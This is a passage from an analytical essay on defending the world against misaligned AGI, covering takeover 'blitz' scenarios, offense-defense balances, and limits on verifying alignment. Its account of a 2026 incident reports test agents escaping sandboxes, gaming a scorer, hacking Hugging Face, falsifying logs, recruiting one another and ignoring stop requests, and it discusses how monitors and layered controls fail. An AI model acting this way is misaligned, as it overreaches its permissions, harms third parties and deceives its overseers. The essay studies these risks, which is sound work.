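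In the fast version, called a "blitz", the AI attacks during its development or soon afterwards, starting from inside the laboratory. It may be superhuman at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning. It attacks power grids, banks and communications, extorts money, and uses the chaos to establish itself. Later it might pay or blackmail people to build robots for it.

One objection to the blitz is that an intelligent AI would wait until it was sure to win. Otto and SammyDMartin answer that an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may prefer a small chance of winning to none. It may also overestimate its chances, or want much less than control of the world. If they are right, the first attempts could come from systems that people can still defeat, and defenders could learn from each failure. A slow takeover would not give defenders this practice, and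 they might be relying on the system that was about to attack to defend them.

### Layers and routes

Safety engineers often compare imperfect layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, because an attack gets through only where the holes line up. If three layers each miss 10 percent of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1 percent of attacks get past all three. If a shared flaw also has a 1 percent chance of defeating all three, about 1.1 percent get through, eleven times as many. If the layers all miss the same attacks, 10 percent get through, so the second and third layers add no protection.

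Layers help only if the attacker has to get past all of them. Otto and SammyDMartin's "single domain theorem" is that the whole defence fails if attack beats defence in just one domain and winning there is sufficient for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, but it is a useful warning against averaging across domains, because excellent computer security doesn't make up for having no defence against a pathogen.

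If there are six such domains and the defenders have a 99 percent chance of holding each, independently, they have only a 94 percent chance of holding all six. To keep the risk from a single attempt below 1 percent, they would need about a 99.83 percent chance in each domain. To keep the total risk from ten attempts below 1 percent, they would need about 99.98 percent.

Otto and SammyDMartin list six domains and estimate the balance between attack and defence in words rather than probabilities. They call these assessments speculative, so the table below records two people's judgement rather than measurements.

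| Domain | Balance today, as they judge it | What they are most unsure about |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Whether people can detect and counter new pathogens as fast as an attacker can create them |
| Computer security | Moderately favours attack | How fast AI finds unknown flaws, and how fast people adopt better defences |
| Propaganda | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Whether truth tends to win when both sides use AI |
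| Manipulation of individuals | Unclear | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions, and whether an AI adviser can protect people |
| Physical security | Depends on the context | How fast defenders can respond, and whether AI invents new weapons |
| Positions in the economy | Uncertain | How much of the economy an AI needs for a takeover |

The last row refers to the idea that aligned AIs could fill every profitable role, leaving an unaligned one no way to gain resources. Otto and SammyDMartin doubt this would work. Aligned AIs would fill only the legal roles, so an unaligned one could still steal, and a takeover may not require much money anyway.

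It is also doubtful that winning in any one of these domains would be enough for an attacker. An AI that controlled every computer on Earth would still need people or robots to keep the power stations running. If winning were enough in only two of the six domains, the defenders' chance in the example above would rise from 94 to 98 percent. But an attacker could also combine partial victories and win without completely beating the defenders in any single domain. For example, it could steal money through hacking and use it to hire people who don't know whom they are working for.

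### Defenders who have to obey the law

An aligned AGI will normally have to obey the law, because its operators do. An unaligned one can break into data centres, steal money and copy itself wherever it likes. Otto and SammyDMartin consider five legal forms that a defending AI could take, each with its own limits:

- A **security company** can protect its clients' computers but can do little outside them.
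- A **police force** can act only within its own territory, and only once somebody has broken a law.
- An **army** can act abroad, but not usually against its own citizens, and it may start a war.
- A **secret service** can break foreign laws, with the same danger if the other country finds out.
- A **sovereign**, meaning an AI that runs the state or closely advises the person who does, has all the state's legal powers. It might need a democratic mandate of its own, and nobody knows whether voters would give it one.

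If B realises that its AGI has gone rogue, it can ask A for help. But B may think the AGI is harmless, or may want the AGI to take over because B believes an AI would run the world better. A would then need police powers to intervene, and those might not apply until B's AGI committed a crime. If an AGI could gain power entirely through persuasion that broke no laws, no lawful defender could stop it.

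Before B launches its system, A's aligned AGI changes the legal position very little. A government that wants to close B's project can already do so, and without the government's support A can't legally close it, however capable its AGI is. After the launch, lawful defenders have some advantages, including money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. Governments can also grant emergency powers, but perhaps not quickly enough to counter a blitz.

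In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, because attack is easier than defence, people wouldn't trust the good AGIs enough to let them do what is necessary, and resources would be limited. He doesn't expect better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve this. The options he considers feasible are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that don't accept human correction.

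The second option would remove the disadvantage of obedience, but it would also remove the usual safeguard against mistakes in alignment. If the friendly AGI turned out to have slightly wrong values, people couldn't correct it.

### The case that defence keeps up

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, finds little historical evidence that new technology gives attackers a lasting advantage, even after technological revolutions, though people have often expected it to. For example, computing has become about ten million times cheaper, but he doesn't think this has greatly changed the balance between hackers and their targets. Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agrees with him that the balance is a crux in the debate over whether humanity could defend itself against a misaligned AGI.

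One explanation for this stability is that defenders adjust. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* gives the example of $10,000 worth of drones that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the ships it saves, so it won't keep losing carriers. Owners of more valuable targets can afford to spend more on protecting them.

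This argument works much better for navies than for the human species. A navy that loses one carrier can study what happened and protect the rest, but a successful takeover would leave nobody to do that. Defenders would need the countermeasure before the first loss, when they might not know that the weapon existed. Tabarrok's history has the same limitation, because it consists of contests between groups of people, all of which humanity survived.

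The amount that both sides invest also matters. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* studies this with simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both cases, growth in investment favours attack when investment is low but defence when it is high enough.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender have the same chance of finding each one, independently. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed.

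| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

A program is in most danger when attackers and defenders are both moderately good at finding its flaws. Before that, most flaws stay hidden and the program is fairly safe. Once both sides can find nearly all the flaws, the defender has repaired nearly all of them. AI could therefore make computers much less secure for some years, which the world would have to survive before computers became much more secure.

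The last row also assumes that the program stays the same and that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. Real systems change constantly, and OpenAI warns that new gaps appear through human error or several changes that look harmless but are dangerous together. It concludes that an organisation can't establish its security once and leave it alone.

Past forecasts are not much help in choosing between the optimists and Byrnes. An article in War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs, notes that attempts to predict changes in the balance between attack and defence have often failed. That is a reason to give some weight to actual attacks by AI, even though none has been a takeover attempt.

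### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards on its released models to measure their full ability. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible.

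Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software service. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

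The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks, but they mistakenly expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that none of this improved their scores.

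The agents were still very effective hackers. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after running their first commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. They divided up the work, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and many of the recipients passed on parts of the work.

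Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. AI agents can keep going despite this because they can test many routes at once and replace a failed one immediately. But every failure can leave a trace. If each action had an independent one in 10,000 chance of alerting somebody, the chance that at least one of the 17,600 would do so is 83 percent. The alert then has to reach a person who understands it and decides to act.

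### How people noticed

OpenAI had several early warnings. In late May, a team there saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. The leaders of the response didn't know how significant the message board was.

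Hugging Face itself detected the attack, using a system in which a language model separates real signals from noise in the company's security data (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, and it found no sign that the attackers had tampered with the public models on its site.

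The defenders faced a restriction that the attackers didn't. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying malicious code from a criminal writing it. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready before they need it, but doesn't conclude that companies should remove such filters. This is a small example of the disadvantage that Otto and SammyDMartin expect for lawful defenders, though the limit came from companies' rules and not from the law. It also complicates the case against open-weight models, since publishing them can help defenders as well as attackers.

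OpenAI didn't realise its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the main attack ended. An alert on 19 July had led its staff to some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI then shut down the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had reported that all the models in the family responsible were shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

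Cleaning up had been difficult even before that. On 19 July, agents running on a different AI model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the shared service. The same day, other agents exploited a publicly known operating system flaw that nobody had fixed on their machine. In the model with ten flaws, that flaw would have counted as one the defender had found.

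### Whether better defences would have worked

After the attack, OpenAI tested some of the safeguards it had left out. The instructions and software around its released products could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack computers outside their task. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every record OpenAI tested.

These results are encouraging but preliminary, and they come from the company whose safeguards had failed. The reviewing model looked at known attacks by agents that had not been trying to get past it. A hundredfold reduction, if it applied directly to the 700 agents, would still leave seven, and one agent was enough to start the main message board. Seven agents would have been much less effective than 700, however, because so much of their success came from sharing discoveries.

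OpenAI has also used its models to search for flaws in its own systems, and wants organisations to have AI agents test their defences continuously. It told the manufacturer of the shared service about the flaws its agents had found there, and helped check the repairs. In this respect the attack made other users of the service safer, as the optimists would expect. But OpenAI predicts that criminals will soon use groups of agents deliberately, in more sophisticated attacks than this one.

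Its advice is to protect each important thing with several independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. Independence may be hard to achieve if the controls are themselves AI systems. The agents in the attack persuaded one another to join in, even when they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and two different OpenAI models took part. Guards built from the same model as the attacker could share its blind spots or be persuaded to join it. Three controls that each fail 10 percent of the time would then all fail together much more often than the 0.1 percent expected if they were independent.

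Attackers can also interfere with the records defenders rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records they examined, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. An agent that wanted to stay hidden from people would have had much more reason to tamper with the records.

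### How far the attack bears on a takeover

The incident resembles the blitz that Otto and SammyDMartin had described a year earlier. It started in a laboratory's own tests. The agents were excellent at hacking, but their goal was far short of world domination and they were mistaken about how to reach it. The incident supports Otto and SammyDMartin's prediction that AI systems will make visible, poorly planned attacks before they can win. One of the investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot and says it might be the last.

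It gives no estimate of *q*, though, because the agents weren't attempting a takeover and behaved fairly cautiously. Fortune quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agent ran destructive commands to its cloud services only as simulations. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down the tests. That wouldn't stop an AGI that had copied itself to computers around the world.

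This was also not a fair test of aligned AGIs as defenders. The argument from resources depends on them having a vast industrial lead over newcomers. Here the attackers ran on the computers of one of the richest AI companies, and the victim was much smaller. The agents also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to stop. A defender that had far more computing power and was watching from the first day might have ended the attack within minutes.

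The attack undermines the assumption that a developer will notice when its own system goes wrong. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The defenders' technology detected the problem several times, but people let it continue because they didn't understand what they were seeing. In their 2025 analysis, Otto and SammyDMartin imagined a logistics AI that passes its safety tests and then secretly spreads, until separate monitoring systems detect it and officials isolate it in time. The monitoring in July worked about as well as in their story, but the officials took much longer to respond.

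### Biology

Evidence from computer security has little bearing on biological attacks, where Otto and SammyDMartin think attackers have the greatest advantage. An infected person can't be restored from a clean copy the way a server can, and a pathogen keeps spreading after its maker has been stopped.

Speed matters even more in an outbreak than in hacking. If infections double every three days, a month's delay would let a hundred cases grow to about 100,000. AI might help people detect an outbreak earlier and design a vaccine faster, but they would still have to manufacture it and get it to everyone. Otto and SammyDMartin mention vaccines that spread from person to person, which would solve the distribution problem, but they aren't sure that such vaccines would be legal or that the public would accept them.

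The attacker faces physical obstacles too. An AI that has designed a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and people or machines to do the work. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences without advanced AI. These checks would be less useful against an AGI that had its own equipment for making DNA. Getting that equipment is possible in the slow scenario but much harder in a blitz.

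People don't need an aligned AGI to install the physical protection that Shulman recommends. If this protection worked well enough, one successful attack in the most worrying domain would no longer be enough for an attacker to win. Until people build it, the defenders' chances depend heavily on whether an unaligned AGI could get access to a laboratory.

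## Whether the condition can be met in principle

Better vaccines, safer computers and a good treaty would improve the defenders' chances. Some researchers think no improvement will ever be enough, because lasting control of AGI is impossible. Others think people could never know an AGI was safe, even if it was. These two claims of impossibility have very different consequences for strong alignment.

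### Four meanings of "possible"

Someone who says that a strongly aligned world is possible could mean any of four things:

1. The description of such a world contains no contradiction.
2. The laws of physics allow such a world.
3. People can reach such a world from where they are now.
4. People can prove that they have reached it.

It is easy to show that the condition is logically consistent and physically possible if every route to safety counts. A world where nobody ever invents the computer is safe from AGI, and it contains no contradiction and breaks no law of physics. It is harder to say whether physics allows a world full of AGIs to stay safe. Humans are some evidence that it does, since they are physical systems with general intelligence and most of them don't want to wipe out humanity. But no human has had a superintelligence's abilities or had to stay trustworthy for a million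 years.

Whether people can reach a safe world depends on politics, how hard the research is and how much time they have. A world can be safe without anyone being able to prove it, so whether safety can be proved is a separate question. Most of the mathematical arguments about AI safety are about whether safety can be proved, though people often cite them as if they were about whether it can be achieved.

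### A perfect harm-checker

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, illustrate the reason with a library catalogue that lists, for every book, whether its author will write a sequel. One author looks up their own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue lists, so that entry is wrong. A program can do the same to any supposed halting-checker by running the checker on its own code and then doing the opposite of what the checker predicts.

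Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use Turing's result to show that nobody can write a perfect harm-checker. Their proof is a reduction, which means they show that a harm-checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a program called Harm. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running that program on that input would harm people.
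2. Take any computation *T* and any input *I*. The computation runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then, once *T* has finished, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if *T* finishes. If *T* runs for ever, it never gets as far as the harmful part.
5. Harm's report on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* finishes. This works for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm can't exist.

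For example, let *T* search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. The new program is harmless only if there is no such number. Goldbach's conjecture says there is none, and mathematicians failed to settle it for more than 250 years. A perfect harm-checker would have to settle it, along with every other question that can be put in this form.

An inspector who can't tell whether a program is safe can forbid it. Alfonseca and colleagues rule this out by defining containment as a control strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. A rule that stopped every harmful program and a few harmless ones would fail this definition, although it would keep everyone alive. So they have proved that no strategy can be both perfectly safe and perfectly permissive for all programs. Strong alignment doesn't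 require a perfectly permissive strategy, and it requires safety only with high probability.

The argument for applying the result to superintelligence assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that its language contains at least one instruction that harms people. An ordinary laptop can also simulate any program within the limits of its memory, yet people still know a good deal about what particular programs on it will do.

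Their own illustration, the busy beaver, has turned out to support this point. A busy beaver is a program of a given size, for a very simple kind of computer, that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the best five-state program anyone had found (five states are roughly five lines of instructions) ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others behaved so irregularly that nobody had proved whether they would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration solved the five-state case by settling the remaining programs with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still unsolvable, and six-state programs can run for vastly longer.

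Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that this practical safety extends to superintelligence, but grant that computability theory can't settle whether it does.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice generalised Turing's result. He proved that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Properties of the code itself, such as its length, are easy to check, but no general method can tell whether a program will ever print the letter X, or whether an AI will ever give a harmful answer.

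The proof is much like the one about the harm-checker. A program that does nothing is safe. If an arbitrary computation *T* is put in front of an unsafe program, the combination behaves like the unsafe program when *T* finishes, and like the program that does nothing when *T* runs for ever. Deciding whether the combination is safe would therefore decide whether *T* finishes.

Safe programs can exist despite Rice's theorem, which applies to safety only because some programs are safe and others are not. People can also prove that a particular program is safe. For example, researchers have proved that the core of the seL4 operating system meets its specification, even though it is written in C, a general-purpose language. Alfonseca and colleagues object that such methods work only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used to schedule trains, while a superintelligence would take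 in the state of the whole world. This is a serious practical difficulty, but neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's shows that it can't be overcome.

Real computers have limited memory, so they must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state. In theory, people could therefore avoid these theorems by waiting to see which happens. In practice, the wait could be far too long, because a computer with one million bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

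Rice's theorem implies that no method can correctly sort every possible AGI into safe and unsafe. This matters most to an inspector who has to judge any AGI that laboratory B submits. The inspector can instead license only systems that come with a proof of safety, because a computer can easily check a proof even if it was extremely hard to find. Some safe systems would not get a licence because nobody had found a proof for them. Their builders would lose money and the public would lose the benefits, but refusing the licence would not put anyone in danger.

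### Building an AI that people can check

Rice's theorem implies that nobody can reliably check an arbitrary AI after it is built. Melo and colleagues therefore propose building AIs from parts already proved safe, and combining the parts only in ways that preserve safety. A few parts can produce an endless variety of systems, each with a safety proof that follows from how it was built.

They also want a guarantee that every AI will stop. An ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed size and does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always stops. If the input has *L* bits, an inspector could in theory try all 2ᴸ possible inputs. In practice there are far too many to try. A thousand bits holds only about 125 letters of text but allows about 10³⁰¹ different inputs, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

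They therefore suggest a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system gives a harmless standard answer instead. Every output people receive has then passed the judge. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge already exists, and they say that defining it would be the main difficulty in practice. A judge for arithmetic answers is easy to write, but one for an AGI that designs medicines would have to determine what each molecule does in the body, so it would itself be a formidable AI.

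*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the study, explains why agents are harder to check. A language model stops after each answer, but an agent calls the model repeatedly and may never stop. The judge might also approve every step but miss their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, and a limit of about 32 final states so that specialists could examine each one.

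Making an AI stop doesn't make it aligned, but only makes it possible, in theory, to decide whether it is aligned. An AGI could also do irreversible harm before it stopped, by releasing a pathogen or by starting another program that had no counter to make it stop.

### Checking neural networks

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a checker for neural networks can have any two of the properties soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. A *sound* checker never certifies a misaligned system, and a *complete* checker never rejects an aligned one. A *tractable* checker has a running time that grows only moderately with the size of the network.

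| What the checker achieves | What it gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | Tractability | Exact solvers, which can take exponentially longer as networks grow |
| Soundness and tractability | Completeness | Programs that calculate limits on a network's output over a restricted range of inputs |
| Completeness and tractability | Soundness | Test scores and human ratings, on which present evaluations rely |

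Checking even simple properties of a standard neural network is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve a huge class of problems for which most experts believe no fast method exists. For an AI that can run any program, Rice's theorem makes this checking undecidable. Agarwal notes that today's language models have limited memory and precision, so only the NP-hardness result strictly applies to them.

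The part about testing assumes that alignment depends on behaviour over so wide a range of inputs that no finite set of tests can settle it. Agarwal's example is a system that receives a number between 0 and 1, answers "yes" if the number is above a threshold, and counts as aligned if that threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 isn't, but their answers differ only for numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tests no number in that range can't distinguish them, so it must either certify both, which makes it unsound, or reject both, which makes it incomplete. More tests narrow the gaps between tested numbers but never close them. Even with 999 tests, a sound checker may have to reject every aligned system whose threshold falls in an interval 0.0005 wide, depending on where the line between aligned and misaligned lies.

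But this proof assumes that the checker can see only the system's answers. A checker that could read the threshold in the system's code would need no tests. Agarwal also ran an experiment without this restriction, training a small network to give an output of at least 0.5 for every input in a certain square and then using the network's weights to calculate the lowest output it could give in larger and larger parts of the square. This method certified 49 percent of the square, which contains infinitely many points, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64 percent or more. So the argument about testing limits only what people can learn from tests. NP-hardness still applies to checkers that read the weights, but it concerns the worst case, and builders who want a certificate can choose networks that are easier to check.

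Agarwal recommends that anyone who claims an AI is safe state which of the three properties they have given up. For strong alignment, completeness is the obvious one to give up, because rejecting a safe system means losing only its benefits. But a fast and sound checker still covers only a restricted range of inputs, and an AGI in the world will meet situations outside that range.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes the much larger claim that each of its five lines of proof is enough to show that alignment is impossible, even if people accept a small rate of error. Großmann, who is a pessimist himself, cites it only for the result that in some settings a strict safety requirement is extremely hard to verify. This result doesn't show that the requirement is impossible to meet, because a system can meet a requirement that nobody can verify.

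### Systems that change themselves

A certificate that an AGI is aligned may stop being valid if the AGI can rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises this objection to the proposal by Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that people can in theory check one fixed, finite system, although it may take far too long, but argues that they would have to check every system the AGI might turn into.

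Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to show that no method can do this for all finite systems. For any computation, a logician can write a sentence that describes a record of the memory's state at every moment. A finite record that fits the sentence exists only if the computation finishes, so a method that could decide which of these sentences have a finite record would solve the halting problem. He also applies Rice's theorem to the property of *staying* safe, and concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether it will stay safe after its next change.

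He argues that a second AGI can't solve this by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to check an AGI would have to be an AGI itself and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they do, which he calls narrow rather than general.

This conclusion depends on his definition of AGI, which requires open-ended self-modification. In the usual sense, an AGI only has to match people across most cognitive tasks, and people manage those tasks without redesigning their brains. Laboratory A could build an AGI that changes itself only after proving that the change is safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices, because each gives up some generality, speed or certainty. Such a sacrifice would be tolerable in a world that kept unrestricted rivals from overtaking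 A's AGI.

### Trusting a successor

An AGI that accepts only changes it can prove safe also faces what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Suppose A's AGI acts only when it can prove the action safe in *F*, a formal system of axioms and rules. It is deciding whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the successor will do, because the successor will be better at planning. It knows only that the successor will prove each action safe in *F* before taking it. To approve the successor, A's AGI has to prove in *F* that any action that can be proved safe in *F* really is safe.

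Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, prevents this. For any statement *P*, if *F* proves "if *F* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *F* also proves *P*. If A's AGI could prove in *F*, for every action, that "if *F* proves this action is safe, then it is safe", it could prove that every action was safe, including the fatal ones. A reliable system can't prove that a fatal action is safe, so the AGI can't approve even an exact copy of itself in this way.

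The easiest case to follow is where *P* is "0 = 1". To prove "if *F* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", *F* would have to prove that it contains no proof of 0 = 1, which means proving its own consistency. Kurt Gödel had already shown in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

Researchers have found partial ways round the obstacle. A's AGI can give its successor a slightly weaker formal system than its own, since a suitably stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation is weaker than the last, so an AGI that starts with ten levels of strength to spare can approve only ten generations. A's AGI could instead check the successor's proofs one at a time before each action, but that would be slow.

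A third approach uses probabilities instead of proofs. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later estimates. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

Strong alignment doesn't require absolute trust in a successor. If each generation of AGI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous successor, the total risk nearly reaches the 1 percent bound after ten generations. If the risk instead starts at 0.5 percent for the first successor and halves with each generation, the total stays within the bound no matter how many generations follow.

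### Whether misalignment is inevitable

In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) say they have proved that full alignment is impossible, and recommend making use of misalignment instead. They assume that any AGI must be able to run any program, given enough memory. They infer from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that nobody could fully predict or control its behaviour.

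The formal proof in the study's *Supplementary Information* establishes a narrower result. It describes an AI agent that simulates an arbitrary computation and gives stable answers only if the computation finishes, so no program can predict, for every such agent, whether its answers will stabilize. The *Supplementary Information* then asserts that steering an AI is impossible for the same reason, but this doesn't follow. A driver can steer a car without being able to predict the whole journey, and an agent whose answers never stabilized could give a different harmless answer every day.

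One proposal is to maintain a population of AIs with different aims that keep one another in check. Its proponents argue that the chance of all the AIs becoming harmful falls exponentially as their number grows, as long as their aims are independent. If each of five AIs independently has a 10 percent chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all five do is 0.001 percent, but the chance that at least one does is about 41 percent. One may be enough for a catastrophe unless the others can stop it.

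The experiments in the version published in 2026, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, don't test whether other AIs could restrain a dangerous one. The language models only exchanged comments, 1,029 in all, in debates about ethics. A human tried to unsettle a group of commercial models, and two open models did the same in a group of open ones. The open models changed their positions more often and expressed a wider range of views. Because the two groups faced different provocation, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the models.

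Großmann calls alignment unsolvable in a more moderate sense. He grants that people can solve narrow, well-specified alignment problems and that the theorems describe the worst case, but he denies that anyone can generally build or certify an AI that meets its target under open-ended conditions. Besides the limits on verification, he cites limits on monitoring. For example, Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Training is also imperfect, because it rewards a measurable approximation of what people want.

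He adds that the same knowledge can be both useful and dangerous. In one of his examples, people ask an AI to write a secure chat program and forbid it to attack software. The AI recognises a previously unknown flaw in a popular encryption library, so it uses an unusual workaround to avoid one of the library's functions. An attentive reader of the program could work out where the flaw is from this workaround.

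Großmann's point about rare failures is the most relevant to the bound. If people use an AI a billion times a day and one use in a trillion goes catastrophically wrong, they can expect a catastrophe about every three years. A widely used AGI would therefore have to be extraordinarily reliable, or people would need other safeguards that stopped most failures from becoming catastrophes. Both are hard, but the arithmetic doesn't show that either is impossible.

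### Machinery that maintains itself

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy believes that people can't control a superintelligence indefinitely. One of his arguments is that even a perfectly obedient AI couldn't obey the order "Disobey!" without disobeying it. No AI can therefore obey every possible order, but nobody needs an AI that can follow contradictory ones.

His broader argument is that a superintelligence would have to work forever without a single fatal error, while it learned, changed and dealt with malicious users. He compares such a system to a perpetual motion machine. But perpetual motion would break a known law of physics, and no known law sets a minimum yearly chance of AI catastrophe. Without such a minimum, the yearly risk could fall fast enough to keep the total risk finite.

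Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety research, and the philosopher Forrest Landry give a reason to expect that the danger would not fall. They consider AGI that can maintain and reproduce its own hardware without people. In outline, their argument is:

1. The parts of this machinery wear out. As the AGI replaces, copies and alters them, the parts come to vary.
2. Variants whose effects happen to help them last and spread become more common. Nobody has to intend this, just as bacteria don't intend to become resistant to antibiotics.
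3. The conditions that suit machines differ from those that people need. Making chips takes extreme heat and poisonous chemicals, for example, while oxygen and water corrode metal.
4. Over time, the machinery therefore changes its surroundings in ways that suit it and harm people.
5. No control system can prevent this for ever, because it can't detect and correct all the effects of such complex machinery on the rest of the world.
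6. In the end, people die out.

If they are right, no world can contain self-sustaining AGI and remain safe for people, whatever aims the AGI starts with. Their argument doesn't apply to a world that never builds such an AGI, and they conclude that nobody should build one. Strong alignment might still be possible, but only by permanently preventing self-sustaining AGI.

An obvious reply is that an aligned AGI that dominated the world would notice the drift and correct it. It could protect its code with the kind of error correction that would let an institution preserve its goals for millions of years. Harmful changes could also arise from the physical effects of billions of machines, which inspecting code would not reveal. But the AGI could measure these effects without predicting them, as a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. It could monitor the air, water and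 temperature that people need, and shut down whatever was damaging them.

Whether this would work depends on how fast the drift and the correction are. Suppose the drift does one unit of damage a year and the AGI repairs a tenth of the accumulated damage each year. The damage then never exceeds ten units, which might be tolerable. If the AGI can repair only half a unit a year, the damage grows without limit.

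The human body faces a similar problem, because cells that multiply unchecked can outcompete their neighbours and become a cancer. The body can suppress them for decades, but often not for ever. Whales have far more cells than people but don't get proportionally more cancer, so better control is possible. Ellen and Landry don't establish rates that would show correction must fail. Nobody has shown that it would succeed for a million years either, since the AGI doing the correcting would also be made of parts that wear out.

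### Hard in practice

Yudkowsky is at least as pessimistic as most of these writers, but for a different reason. He thinks a safe world could exist but doubts that people can reach it in time. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he was not arguing that anything was impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that really work.

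If Yudkowsky is right, a fifty-year halt might give people enough time to discover what the textbook would contain. But if Ellen and Landry are right, no amount of research would make it safe to end the halt.

### Guarantees that depend on a model

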